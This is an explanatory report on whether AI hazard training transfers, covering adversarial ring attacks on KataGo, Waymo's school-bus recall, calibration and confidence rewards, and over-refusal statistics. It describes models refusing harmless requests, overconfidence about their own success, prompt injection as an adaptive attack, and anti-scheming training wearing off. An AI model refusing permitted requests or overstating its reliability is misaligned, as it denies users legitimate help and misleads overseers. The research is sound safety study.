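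From December 2022, KataGo's developer responded to the attack by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when they trained that attacker further against the new version, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The further training used only 8% of the computing power that the defence had used, and it barely changed the attacker's strategy.

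Tseng and colleagues also found a way of tricking the program into needlessly giving away two stones, after which the rules stop it from taking one back. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the newer attacks to the training. The researchers responded with another version of the ring attack, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of the program, even when the program searched very extensively before each move.

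The developer may have used too few examples, so the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, beat it with yet another ring in 81% of games when the program did a moderate amount of searching.

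People find these rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against, but each variation was almost a new hazard for the program. Developers therefore can't rely on their own sense of similarity to judge whether a test measures near or far transfer.

These tests were harsher than most real hazards, because each new attacker practised against the finished program until it found a weakness. Icy roads, floods and tornadoes don't adapt in this way, so the Go results are a better guide to prompt injection, where attackers can keep trying. The defence still helped somewhat, since the final program was harder to beat than the original when it searched for longer. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training lacked variety, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that more varied exercises transfer better.

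### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and issued a formal recall in December. It reported no collisions from the fault. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software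 recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered the correction sufficient and refused to suspend service in school districts.

The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, complained that five had occurred after Waymo announced the update, but most or all of them probably happened in the 12 days when Waymo was still installing it. The later cases are better evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests, and two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A school police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that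 human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning".

The cars may have improved nonetheless. In Austin, they averaged about 1.5 violations a week before mid-November and 0.6 a week over the next two months. Schools were closed for part of those two months, so the true improvement was probably smaller, and five violations are too few for a precise estimate.

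One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether it was a school bus with active signals. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, states that the worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles, apparently all driven by humans, passed the same bus. Correcting the car's reasoning about blocked buses could not have prevented this violation, because the car was right to stop and ask, and the mistake was the worker's.

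Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing in November 2026 whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents that the regulator had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction, but the period after installation was also much longer. To use invented numbers, if there were 40 incidents in the two months before the correction and 60 in the nine months after, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. The review is not a finding that the correction failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March.

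Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars for other faults. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The police fault and the school bus fault may have quite different causes in the software, even though waiting for an officer and waiting for a school bus are nearly the same task to a person. This could explain why cars that had learned to wait for school buses still failed to wait for police.

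All this is only indirect evidence about hazard training, because the recall report describes a software change but doesn't specify whether engineers trained a model on more school buses or altered a rule. Still, it shows that correcting one known cause of a hazard can leave others in place.

### Later training can undo a skill

A model doesn't lose skills through disuse, but developers rarely leave one unchanged for years. They train it further to improve it, and the new training can overwrite what it learned before. This could have happened to Pomerleau's steering network when it trained on a long straight road.

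A little mathematics shows how. Let L_old be the model's loss on the old hazards and L_new its loss on a new task. The gradient of each loss, written g_old or g_new, is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that loss fastest. Training on the new task moves the parameters a small step of size η in the direction opposite to g_new. The loss on the old hazards then changes by approximately

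−η (g_old · g_new)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive and the new training also improves the old skill, which is called transfer. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and the old loss rises. Training on the new task doesn't correct this, because its loss doesn't measure performance on the old hazards.

Developers can prevent the damage by mixing old hazards into the new training. If the old examples have weight w, the change becomes

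−η (g_old · g_new + w |g_old|²)

The added term can only lower the old loss. For example, if the first product is −2 and |g_old|² is 4, any weight above 0.5 keeps the old skill from getting worse.

The Go experiments fit this account. After nine rounds, the program could still beat all its earlier attackers, and Tseng and colleagues attribute this to keeping games from every round in its training data.

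The evidence on Claude is encouraging but limited. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution, and trained all four further with reinforcement learning. The three kept their advantage, and their behaviour continued to improve. But the researchers used only exercises that reward harmless behaviour, which probably pushed the models in a similar direction to the earlier training. Long training on programming or office work would be a harder test. The effects of training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, have partly worn off under later training.

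Waymo's August 2025 release is a practical example of the same risk. The feature that avoids blocking buses already existed, but it caused this fault only after engineers changed how the software makes predictions. An old test result may therefore not apply after an update, though developers can repeat the whole test each time.

### Withholding a kind of hazard

To settle whether far transfer occurs, researchers would have to leave a whole kind of hazard out of training, not just the examples used in the test. Suppose they have a dozen kinds, including blackmail, hidden fraud and prompt injection. From the same starting model, they would train one version on all twelve, another on every kind except hidden fraud, and a third on none. Ordinary exercises would make up the difference in data. They would then test all three versions on hidden fraud and repeat the procedure for each of the other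 kinds.

Let q₀ be the failure rate on fraud without hazard training, q₁ the rate when fraud was left out and q₂ the rate when it was included. The share of the benefit that transfers is

(q₀ − q₁) / (q₀ − q₂)

If the three rates are 20%, 14% and 2%, the share is 6/18, or one third. A share of 1 would mean the model gained as much from training on the other hazards as from training on fraud itself. A negative share would mean training on the other hazards made it worse at handling fraud.

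With 20 runs of each version, chance could easily hide the difference between 20% and 14%. A thousand runs would be enough to detect it, but researchers can't learn from fraud scenarios alone how well the training transfers to other hazards, so they need to test many kinds of hazard as well as do many runs. Someone outside the training team should choose the scenarios and keep them secret, because designers who know the scenarios may build the answers into their training data. The tests should also include harmless situations that resemble the hazards, to detect over-caution. Repeating the tests after further training would show whether the ability lasts.

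Researchers could run the experiment twice, once with examples that only show the right action and once with examples that also explain it. If the share stayed near zero both times, hazard training would be teaching little more than a set of answers. A high share both times would suggest a general ability, while a high share only with explanations would suggest that the result depends on how developers design the training.

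## Whether an AI system's confidence becomes more accurate

A system whose skills don't transfer to a new hazard can still avoid harm if it detects that it can't handle the hazard and stops. So the second disputed point is whether hazard training makes a system's confidence more accurate. If AI systems respond to this training as drivers are thought to respond to skid courses, their confidence should rise faster than their competence.

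### How researchers measure the error

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bands by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. They average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

calibration error = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

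Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | 400 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 75% and above | 600 | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so underconfidence in the lower band and overconfidence in the upper band both add to the error. Over all 1,000 answers, the model's average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 73%, so it is overconfident by only 5 points overall.

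A model can also be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If this model had stated 73% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

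### Image classifiers that trained on attacks

An image classifier gives every possible label a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how much they had to alter each picture before a classifier changed its label, then sorted the pictures into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest to attack. Even on the unaltered pictures, the classifiers were generally overconfident in the groups that were easy to attack, with confidence well above accuracy. In the groups that were hard to attack, confidence was almost equal to accuracy.

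Adversarial training drills a model on these weak spots, so it might correct the overconfidence. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary versions of the same designs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, most of the ordinary models labelled about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, and most of the adversarially trained ones about 85%. Under a strong set of attacks, the ordinary models got none right and the adversarially trained ones got about half right.

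Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as high confidence in wrong answers, and the adversarially trained models were consistently less confident when they were wrong. But a model can also improve on this measure by lowering its confidence in everything. For example, a model that always states 50% looks less overconfident than one that states 95% when right and 70% when wrong, though the second is far more useful.

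Grabinski and colleagues also report an average calibration error of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 models and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones on unaltered pictures. The first figure is hard to believe under the usual formula, which gives an error of only 0.05 for a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence. An adjustable exponent in their definition may explain the figure, since a high setting would bring the result closer to the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence band. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

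Later work casts doubt even on the direction of the effect. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, found a calibration error of 0.03 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 0.21 for an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the figures were 0.04 and 0.09. They also altered the pictures to raise the model's confidence without changing the labels it predicted. This cut the adversarially trained ImageNet model's calibration error from 0.09 to below 0.01, so the model had probably been underconfident. The same kind of alteration made the ordinary model's calibration error much worse.

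The disagreement seems to arise partly because researchers compare different models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduces Grabinski and colleagues' result with models similar to some of theirs, finding average calibration errors of 0.27 for ordinary models and 0.09 for adversarially trained ones. Across a broader and more varied set of models, however, adversarial training made calibration worse.

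*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss but does not explicitly enforce calibration. An adversarially trained classifier gets many attacked pictures wrong, so moderate confidence is appropriate for those pictures. It may then be only moderately confident on ordinary pictures too, even though it usually gets those right. Such underconfidence would be nearly the opposite of the effect expected from the skid-course argument.

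Qin and colleagues instead used attacks to find where a model should be less confident. Normally the training label for a picture of a cat gives "cat" a probability of 100%. They softened the labels of pictures that were easy to attack. With ten possible labels and a softening of 0.2, "cat" gets 82% and each of the others 2%. Their program kept softening the labels in any group where the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy on separate pictures. This improved calibration, particularly on pictures unlike those in training. The method resembles insight training in that it teaches the model where its skill is unreliable instead of drilling it until it succeeds.

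### When overconfidence looks like skill

Badly scaled confidence can also make a model look more competent than it is. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this with programs that classify short texts, such as film reviews. These programs give each label a score and turn the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a number T, the temperature, changes the confidence but not the label:

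probability of label c = exp(score of c / T) / Σ exp(score of each label / T)

Suppose "positive" scores 2 and "negative" scores 0. The model is 88% confident when T is 1 and more than 99.9999% confident when T is 0.1, but it answers "positive" both times.

An attacker typically replaces one word at a time and keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence. If a new word cuts the "positive" score from 2 to 1.5, confidence falls from 88% to 82% at a temperature of 1, so the attacker knows that the change helped. At a temperature of 0.1, confidence barely moves, so the attacker can hardly tell which changes help. Text that would fool the model still exists, but the attacker is much less likely to find it.

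On film reviews, an ordinary model kept 20% accuracy under one such attack. When Raina and colleagues made the same model extremely confident, its accuracy under attack seemed to rise to 59%. They then corrected the temperature, searched again for attack texts and tested those texts on the overconfident model, whose accuracy fell back to 20%. One adversarial training method accidentally produced a model with this extreme confidence. After the same correction, that model's accuracy under attack fell from 61% to 23%, close to the ordinary model's. Some other methods made smaller but seemingly real gains, to between 24% and 27%.

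This is worse than the problem with skid courses, because here overconfidence makes the test itself inaccurate. The artificially confident model's failure rate appeared to drop from 80% to 41%, although its true failure rate had not changed. Under the break-even formula, a developer could then almost double the model's exposure to attacks.

Good calibration doesn't protect a model from attack. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several ways of getting language models to state their confidence. One of them made the models much less overconfident but more vulnerable to attacks.

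### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Suppose a language model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so the model scores highest by always guessing. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds, so it doesn't encourage the model to say when it is guessing.

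Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence and subtract the squared gap between that and the outcome:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
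|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

Honesty pays best. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance. The average reward is then p², so it is also highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

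Both parts of the reward matter. If the model were scored only on the squared gap, an honest confidence of 60% would incur an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would incur none. The penalty's formula matters too. With a common logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%.

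Damani and colleagues' reward doesn't stop the model from guessing, since even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average. But the model scores higher on average if it reports low confidence in a guess, so a user can ignore answers whose stated confidence is too low given the harm a mistake could do.

### What the new reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

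| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with squared gap | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward produced something close to what the skid-course argument predicts. A model that always claims certainty has a calibration error of one minus its accuracy, which would be 0.37 on the trained task and 0.46 on the others. Damani and colleagues found exactly these errors, so the model was probably claiming near-certainty almost every time. Before training, its average confidence was at most about 93% on either kind of task. On the trained task, its accuracy rose by 23 points, probably much more than its confidence did. On the other tasks, its confidence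 rose by at least about 7 points, while its accuracy rose by less than one.

The model's calibration improved on the trained task. It became more overconfident only on tasks it had not practised, where its confidence carried over without its new skill. A test on the trained task alone would have shown only the improvement.

The squared-gap reward prevented this but lowered accuracy on the trained task by about one point. In a similar experiment with mathematics problems, calibration error on other tasks also rose with the ordinary reward, from 0.45 to 0.49, but fell to 0.25 with the squared-gap reward. An error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large, though, and the models sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

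Simply asking a model to think about its uncertainty helped much less. When Damani and colleagues gave the model trained on the ordinary reward the same instructions to analyse its doubts, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on the trained task and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the others.

### Whether failure teaches modesty

Errorful learning suggests a system should become less overconfident after failing a few times. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. A model gained $1 for each accepted contract it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half, and the model could look back on all its earlier attempts and results.

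Every model began overconfident and remained so, predicting success more than half the time even after several failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or the share of contracts it accepted, and it made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions somewhat but became much choosier, and by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half. Its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete. All the models made roughly rational choices given their own estimates, so their losses came mainly from errors in those estimates.

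In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of success after every step of a longer programming task. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

Kaddour and colleagues found similar overconfidence when they had a second copy of each model judge the first copy's finished work on 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success, but 35% of its attempts succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

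Telling the second copy to look for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on good and bad work, so the model had become more pessimistic but no better at telling the two apart. Claude's confidence fell somewhat more on bad work, but with 100 tasks this could be chance. When Claude judged unfinished attempts, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its true success rate. The estimate fell for attempts that succeeded as well as for those that failed.

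The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may predict their own success better. The studies also showed the models failures or asked them to look for problems, which is a weaker test than training them because it doesn't change their parameters.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent on text-based simulations of household tasks. The agent estimated its chance of eventual success at every step, and the training scored each estimate by the squared difference between it and the final outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in four versions of the training, while the agent still completed about 20% of tasks.

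Hathidara also trained a comparison version that earned rewards for succeeding and for stating its confidence in the right format, but not for stating it accurately. This version failed about as often as the others, yet its calibration error stayed at 0.43. Overconfidence fell only when training also scored the accuracy of the stated confidence.

Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and a constant low estimate would also have had a small calibration error. But the agent also became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, even from the first step, and its discrimination in the first three steps of a task rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. It did not become better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though it showed some sign of learning this in a second simulated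 environment.

### Training a model to decline

Abstention training rewards a model for declining, asking or handing over when it is likely to fail. The points rule from the first section is one method. It scores a mistake lower than no answer. Ordinary training can make models worse at abstaining. Damani and colleagues cite a benchmark on which training models to reason often had this effect.

Insight training for drivers, such as Gregersen's, has much the same aim. The benefit of both depends on whether the learner becomes cautious in general or learns to recognise the situations it can't handle.

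Suppose an agent would fail 40 of 100 risky tasks. If it declines 30 at random, it will avoid about 12 failures but still fail about 28 of the other 70, or 40%. If 20 of the 30 tasks it declines are ones it would have failed, it will fail only 20 of the other 70, or about 29%. General caution lowers exposure (E in the formula), while telling which tasks are likely to fail also lowers the failure rate (p). In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 mainly became more cautious, which still helped because it already had some ability to tell hard contracts from easy ones.

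A driver who doubts her skill can stay home whenever ice is forecast, even if she doesn't know which bend is dangerous. An agent that reads email all day could avoid hidden attacks this way only by declining to read any email. Otherwise, it has to notice something suspicious in a particular message, and a well-disguised attack gives it little reason to doubt itself. Training that penalizes mistakes too heavily could also make it refuse harmless messages.

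Training a model to state accurate probabilities lets users apply a different threshold for each task, whereas a model trained to decline under one penalty for errors may decline too rarely or too often when the stakes change. This advantage still depends on the model acting on the probability it states.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test the skid-course worry directly by extending the transfer experiment from the previous section, in which they leave some kinds of hazard out of training. They would measure confidence as well as success, both before and after the training. If c₀ and s₀ are average confidence and success before training, and c₁ and s₁ are the same quantities afterwards, then

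change in overconfidence = (c₁ − c₀) − (s₁ − s₀)

The results might look like these invented ones:

| Hazards | Success | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 60% → 90% | 75% → 95% | 15 → 5 points |
| Left out | 60% → 65% | 75% → 90% | 15 → 25 points |

The worry about overconfidence would be justified for the hazards left out of training, even though the model had become more competent and better calibrated on the hazards it practised. With 1,000 scenarios of each kind before training and 1,000 after, chance could shift the estimated change by about 4 points either way, so a rise of 10 points would be easy to detect.

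Researchers should train at least three versions of the same starting model: one on ordinary exercises, one on hazards with a right-or-wrong reward, and one on the same hazards with a reward for accurate confidence. If overconfidence about hazards left out of training rose only in the second version, the right-or-wrong reward would be the cause, and developers could change it. If it rose in both hazard-trained versions, practice with hazards would be the more likely cause.

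Researchers should have the model estimate its chance of success before each attempt and then choose whether to act, with a real penalty for failure. For classifiers, they should also correct the temperature before searching for attacks, so that they don't mistake overconfidence for skill.

Damani and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design, but with quiz questions in place of hazards.

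## What happens when rare events are common in training

The third disputed point is base rates, because hazard training can also make a system overestimate how common hazards are and become over-cautious. Developers show a model far more hazards than it will meet in use, because it would otherwise learn little from them. But a model trained on half hazards and half safe cases also learns that half of all cases are hazards, so a self-driving car may brake for a drifting plastic bag.

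### How large the error is

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 90% means odds of 9. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of a hazard = base-rate odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the model's observations are in a hazard than in a safe case. If hazards look the same in training as in use, only the base-rate odds differ between the two. Replacing the training odds with the real ones gives

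true odds = model's odds × (real hazard odds / training hazard odds)

Suppose a hazard occurs once in 10,000 cases but makes up half the training data. The odds of the hazard are then 1 to 1 in training but 1 to 9,999 in reality. If the model outputs a 90% probability of a hazard, its odds are 9 to 1. Adjusted for the hazard's real frequency, the odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

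Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose a warning sign appears in 9% of hazards and 1% of safe cases. A million real cases include 100 hazards, 9 with the sign, and 999,900 safe cases, about 9,999 with it. Only 9 of the 10,008 cases with the sign are dangerous.

Strong evidence largely overcomes the problem. Correcting the base rate lowers a stated probability of 99.9999% only to about 99%, so the wrong base rate causes the largest errors in ambiguous cases.

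### Whether to brake anyway

A small risk can still justify braking. If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and p is the true probability of a hazard, braking is right when

1,000 × p > 1 − p

This means the car should brake only if p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At 0.09%, just below this threshold, it should not brake, because braking would cause about 1,110 false alarms for every real hazard, and together they would be worse than missing the hazard. If a missed hazard were 1,200 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake at 0.09%.

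A developer who applies the 0.1% threshold to the uncorrected probability counts the danger twice. A stated 0.1% corresponds to a true risk of about one in ten million, so the car would brake for almost anything. To use the uncorrected probabilities, the developer would need to raise the braking threshold to about 91%.

### Evidence from medicine

The clearest measurements come from medical risk prediction, where researchers often balance their data because few patients have the disease. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested three ways of doing this with logistic regression: discarding common cases, duplicating rare ones, and using SMOTE, which invents rare cases by blending real ones. The study used simulated patients and data on 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, about a fifth of them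 malignant.

The formula predicts how much balancing should inflate the odds. Converted from a logarithmic scale, the errors they measured are close to the predictions:

| Data | Real rate | Predicted inflation of the odds | Measured inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30% | 2.3 times | at least 2 times |
| Tumours | 19% | 4.2 times | 3.7 to 4.5 times |
| Simulation | 10% | 9 times | at least 8 times |
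| Simulation | 1% | 99 times | at least 90 times |

Balancing did not make the models better at ranking patients by risk. It helped them find more malignant tumours at a threshold of 50%, but lowering the original model's threshold had much the same effect and left its probabilities unchanged. Using a balanced model to treat every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have been worse than treating nobody.

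Later studies have mostly had similar results. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a study in which researchers built 1,566 prediction models from four health databases and found that balancing led to overestimated risks, generally without improving the ranking. The review also found that none of 71 empirical studies in its collection had reported any measure of calibration, so such errors could easily go unnoticed. The size of the harm depends on the method, though. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) used models built from decision trees and found that SMOTE added only 0.009 to the calibration error. Discarding common cases raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most unbalanced dataset, largely because so little data remained.

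van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that balancing the data and then correcting the probabilities is worthwhile only if balancing improves the ranking. It didn't in their study, but simulated cars did become more skilful after practising with invented dangers, so hazard training followed by a correction may be worthwhile for them.

### Needless refusal

A chatbot doesn't usually state how likely a request is to be harmful, so researchers look for over-caution in its refusals. In one example from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B refused to reply because its answer might seem discriminatory. Earlier research had found that abuse detectors often associate group names with harm because their training data is skewed. Skewed data may also explain this refusal, but Al Hasan and Biswas tested finished models,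 so they can't show that base rates were the cause.

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. To measure it, researchers collect harmless prompts that look risky, then usually have other models judge the replies. The judges need careful instructions, because a reply can sound helpful and still withhold what the user asked for. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts such replies as refusals.

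Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in August 2026 and counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed. Three of the collections of harmless prompts gave these rates:

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
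| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The models have nearly solved XSTest, the oldest of the three, but not the harder collections. All three contain prompts chosen to provoke refusals, so ordinary users should see far fewer refusals. Companies also run separate filters, which can block a request before the model finishes answering. Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, so a user sending those prompts would have been refused or blocked about 24% of the time instead of 6%.

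Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports lower rates on the company's own test, which leaves out such filters. The model refused none of the harmless requests when it had no standing instructions, and 0.34% when it had the instructions used on the company's website. Those instructions also raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the test results hold in ordinary use. In a million requests, the instructions would prevent about 5 harmful replies and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or roughly 700 for each harmful reply prevented. The instructions would be worthwhile only if a harmful reply were more than about 700 times as bad as a needless refusal. The real number of needless refusals is probably much lower, because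 every harmless request in the test was about a sensitive subject.

Refusing more often doesn't reliably make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models on OR-Bench and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts. These rates had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful requests. Airavata, which refused the most, still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful prompts, whereas Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both measures. With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, so a moderate trade-off remains possible.

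A model can err by complying with harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. A developer can move the model's threshold for refusing, which reduces one error but increases the other, or improve its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, which can reduce both errors. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests about computer security much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, which looks like the effect of a moved threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made fewer errors of both kinds than its predecessors.

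### Needless braking

The evidence of over-caution is much weaker for driving. According to *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), training on scenes chosen for their danger may bias a car towards worst cases.

By halfway through training, the program that Mei and colleagues used was generating a new dangerous scene in 90% of practice runs, a far higher share than on any real road. Yet even the car they trained on unrestricted attacks completed about as many routes in ordinary traffic as the one trained only on recordings (75.7% against 73.7%).

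Route completion could still hide some needless braking, because a car that crashes less will finish more routes even if it also brakes needlessly more often. The simulator also gave the car the positions and movements of nearby vehicles, so it never had to distinguish a child from a plastic bag in a blurred image. A wrong base rate matters most in such ambiguous cases, so a car that relies on cameras could brake needlessly much more often. To measure this, researchers would have to count how often each car brakes hard when no hazard is present.

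An older experiment did produce a hesitant car, though not by training on hazards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a program that learned in simulation to keep as far from other traffic as possible. At a real junction in California, when traffic was sparse, it often waited briefly after another part of the system had judged a left turn safe. In denser traffic, it was more likely to go as soon as it could. The researchers gave no figures for the delays, but the result suggests that the choice of reward can make a car hesitant whatever the base rate of hazards.

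### Remedies and their costs

Developers can restore the base rate during training by giving safe cases more weight. For the one-in-10,000 hazard, each safe case would need 9,999 times the weight of a hazard. The hazards would then count for almost nothing in the loss, which is the problem that led developers to add them. As a compromise, Bansal and colleagues gave invented examples in ChauffeurNet a tenth of the normal weight. With equal numbers of hazards and safe cases, that would lower the apparent hazard rate from one in 2 to one in 11.

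Correcting the output is easier and leaves the training unchanged. Liu found that adjusting the probabilities after training cut calibration error by up to 66% with almost no loss in ranking. But developers need the real base rate to use the formula. If the hazard in the example occurs once in 5,000 cases instead of once in 10,000, the true risk is 0.18% and the car should brake after all. Base rates can also differ between cities, or rise when attackers discover a weakness.

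The formula also assumes that the hazards in training look like real ones. Liu found that the formula corrected the probabilities after researchers discarded common cases, but not after they used SMOTE to invent rare ones, because the invented cases changed what the rare class looked like. Developers who invent hazards for AI systems may have the same problem. They could adjust the probabilities using real cases instead, but 100,000 real cases would contain only about ten hazards.

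Chatbots are harder to correct. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities a model gives to a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot". But this measures how likely the model is to refuse, not how dangerous it estimates the request to be.

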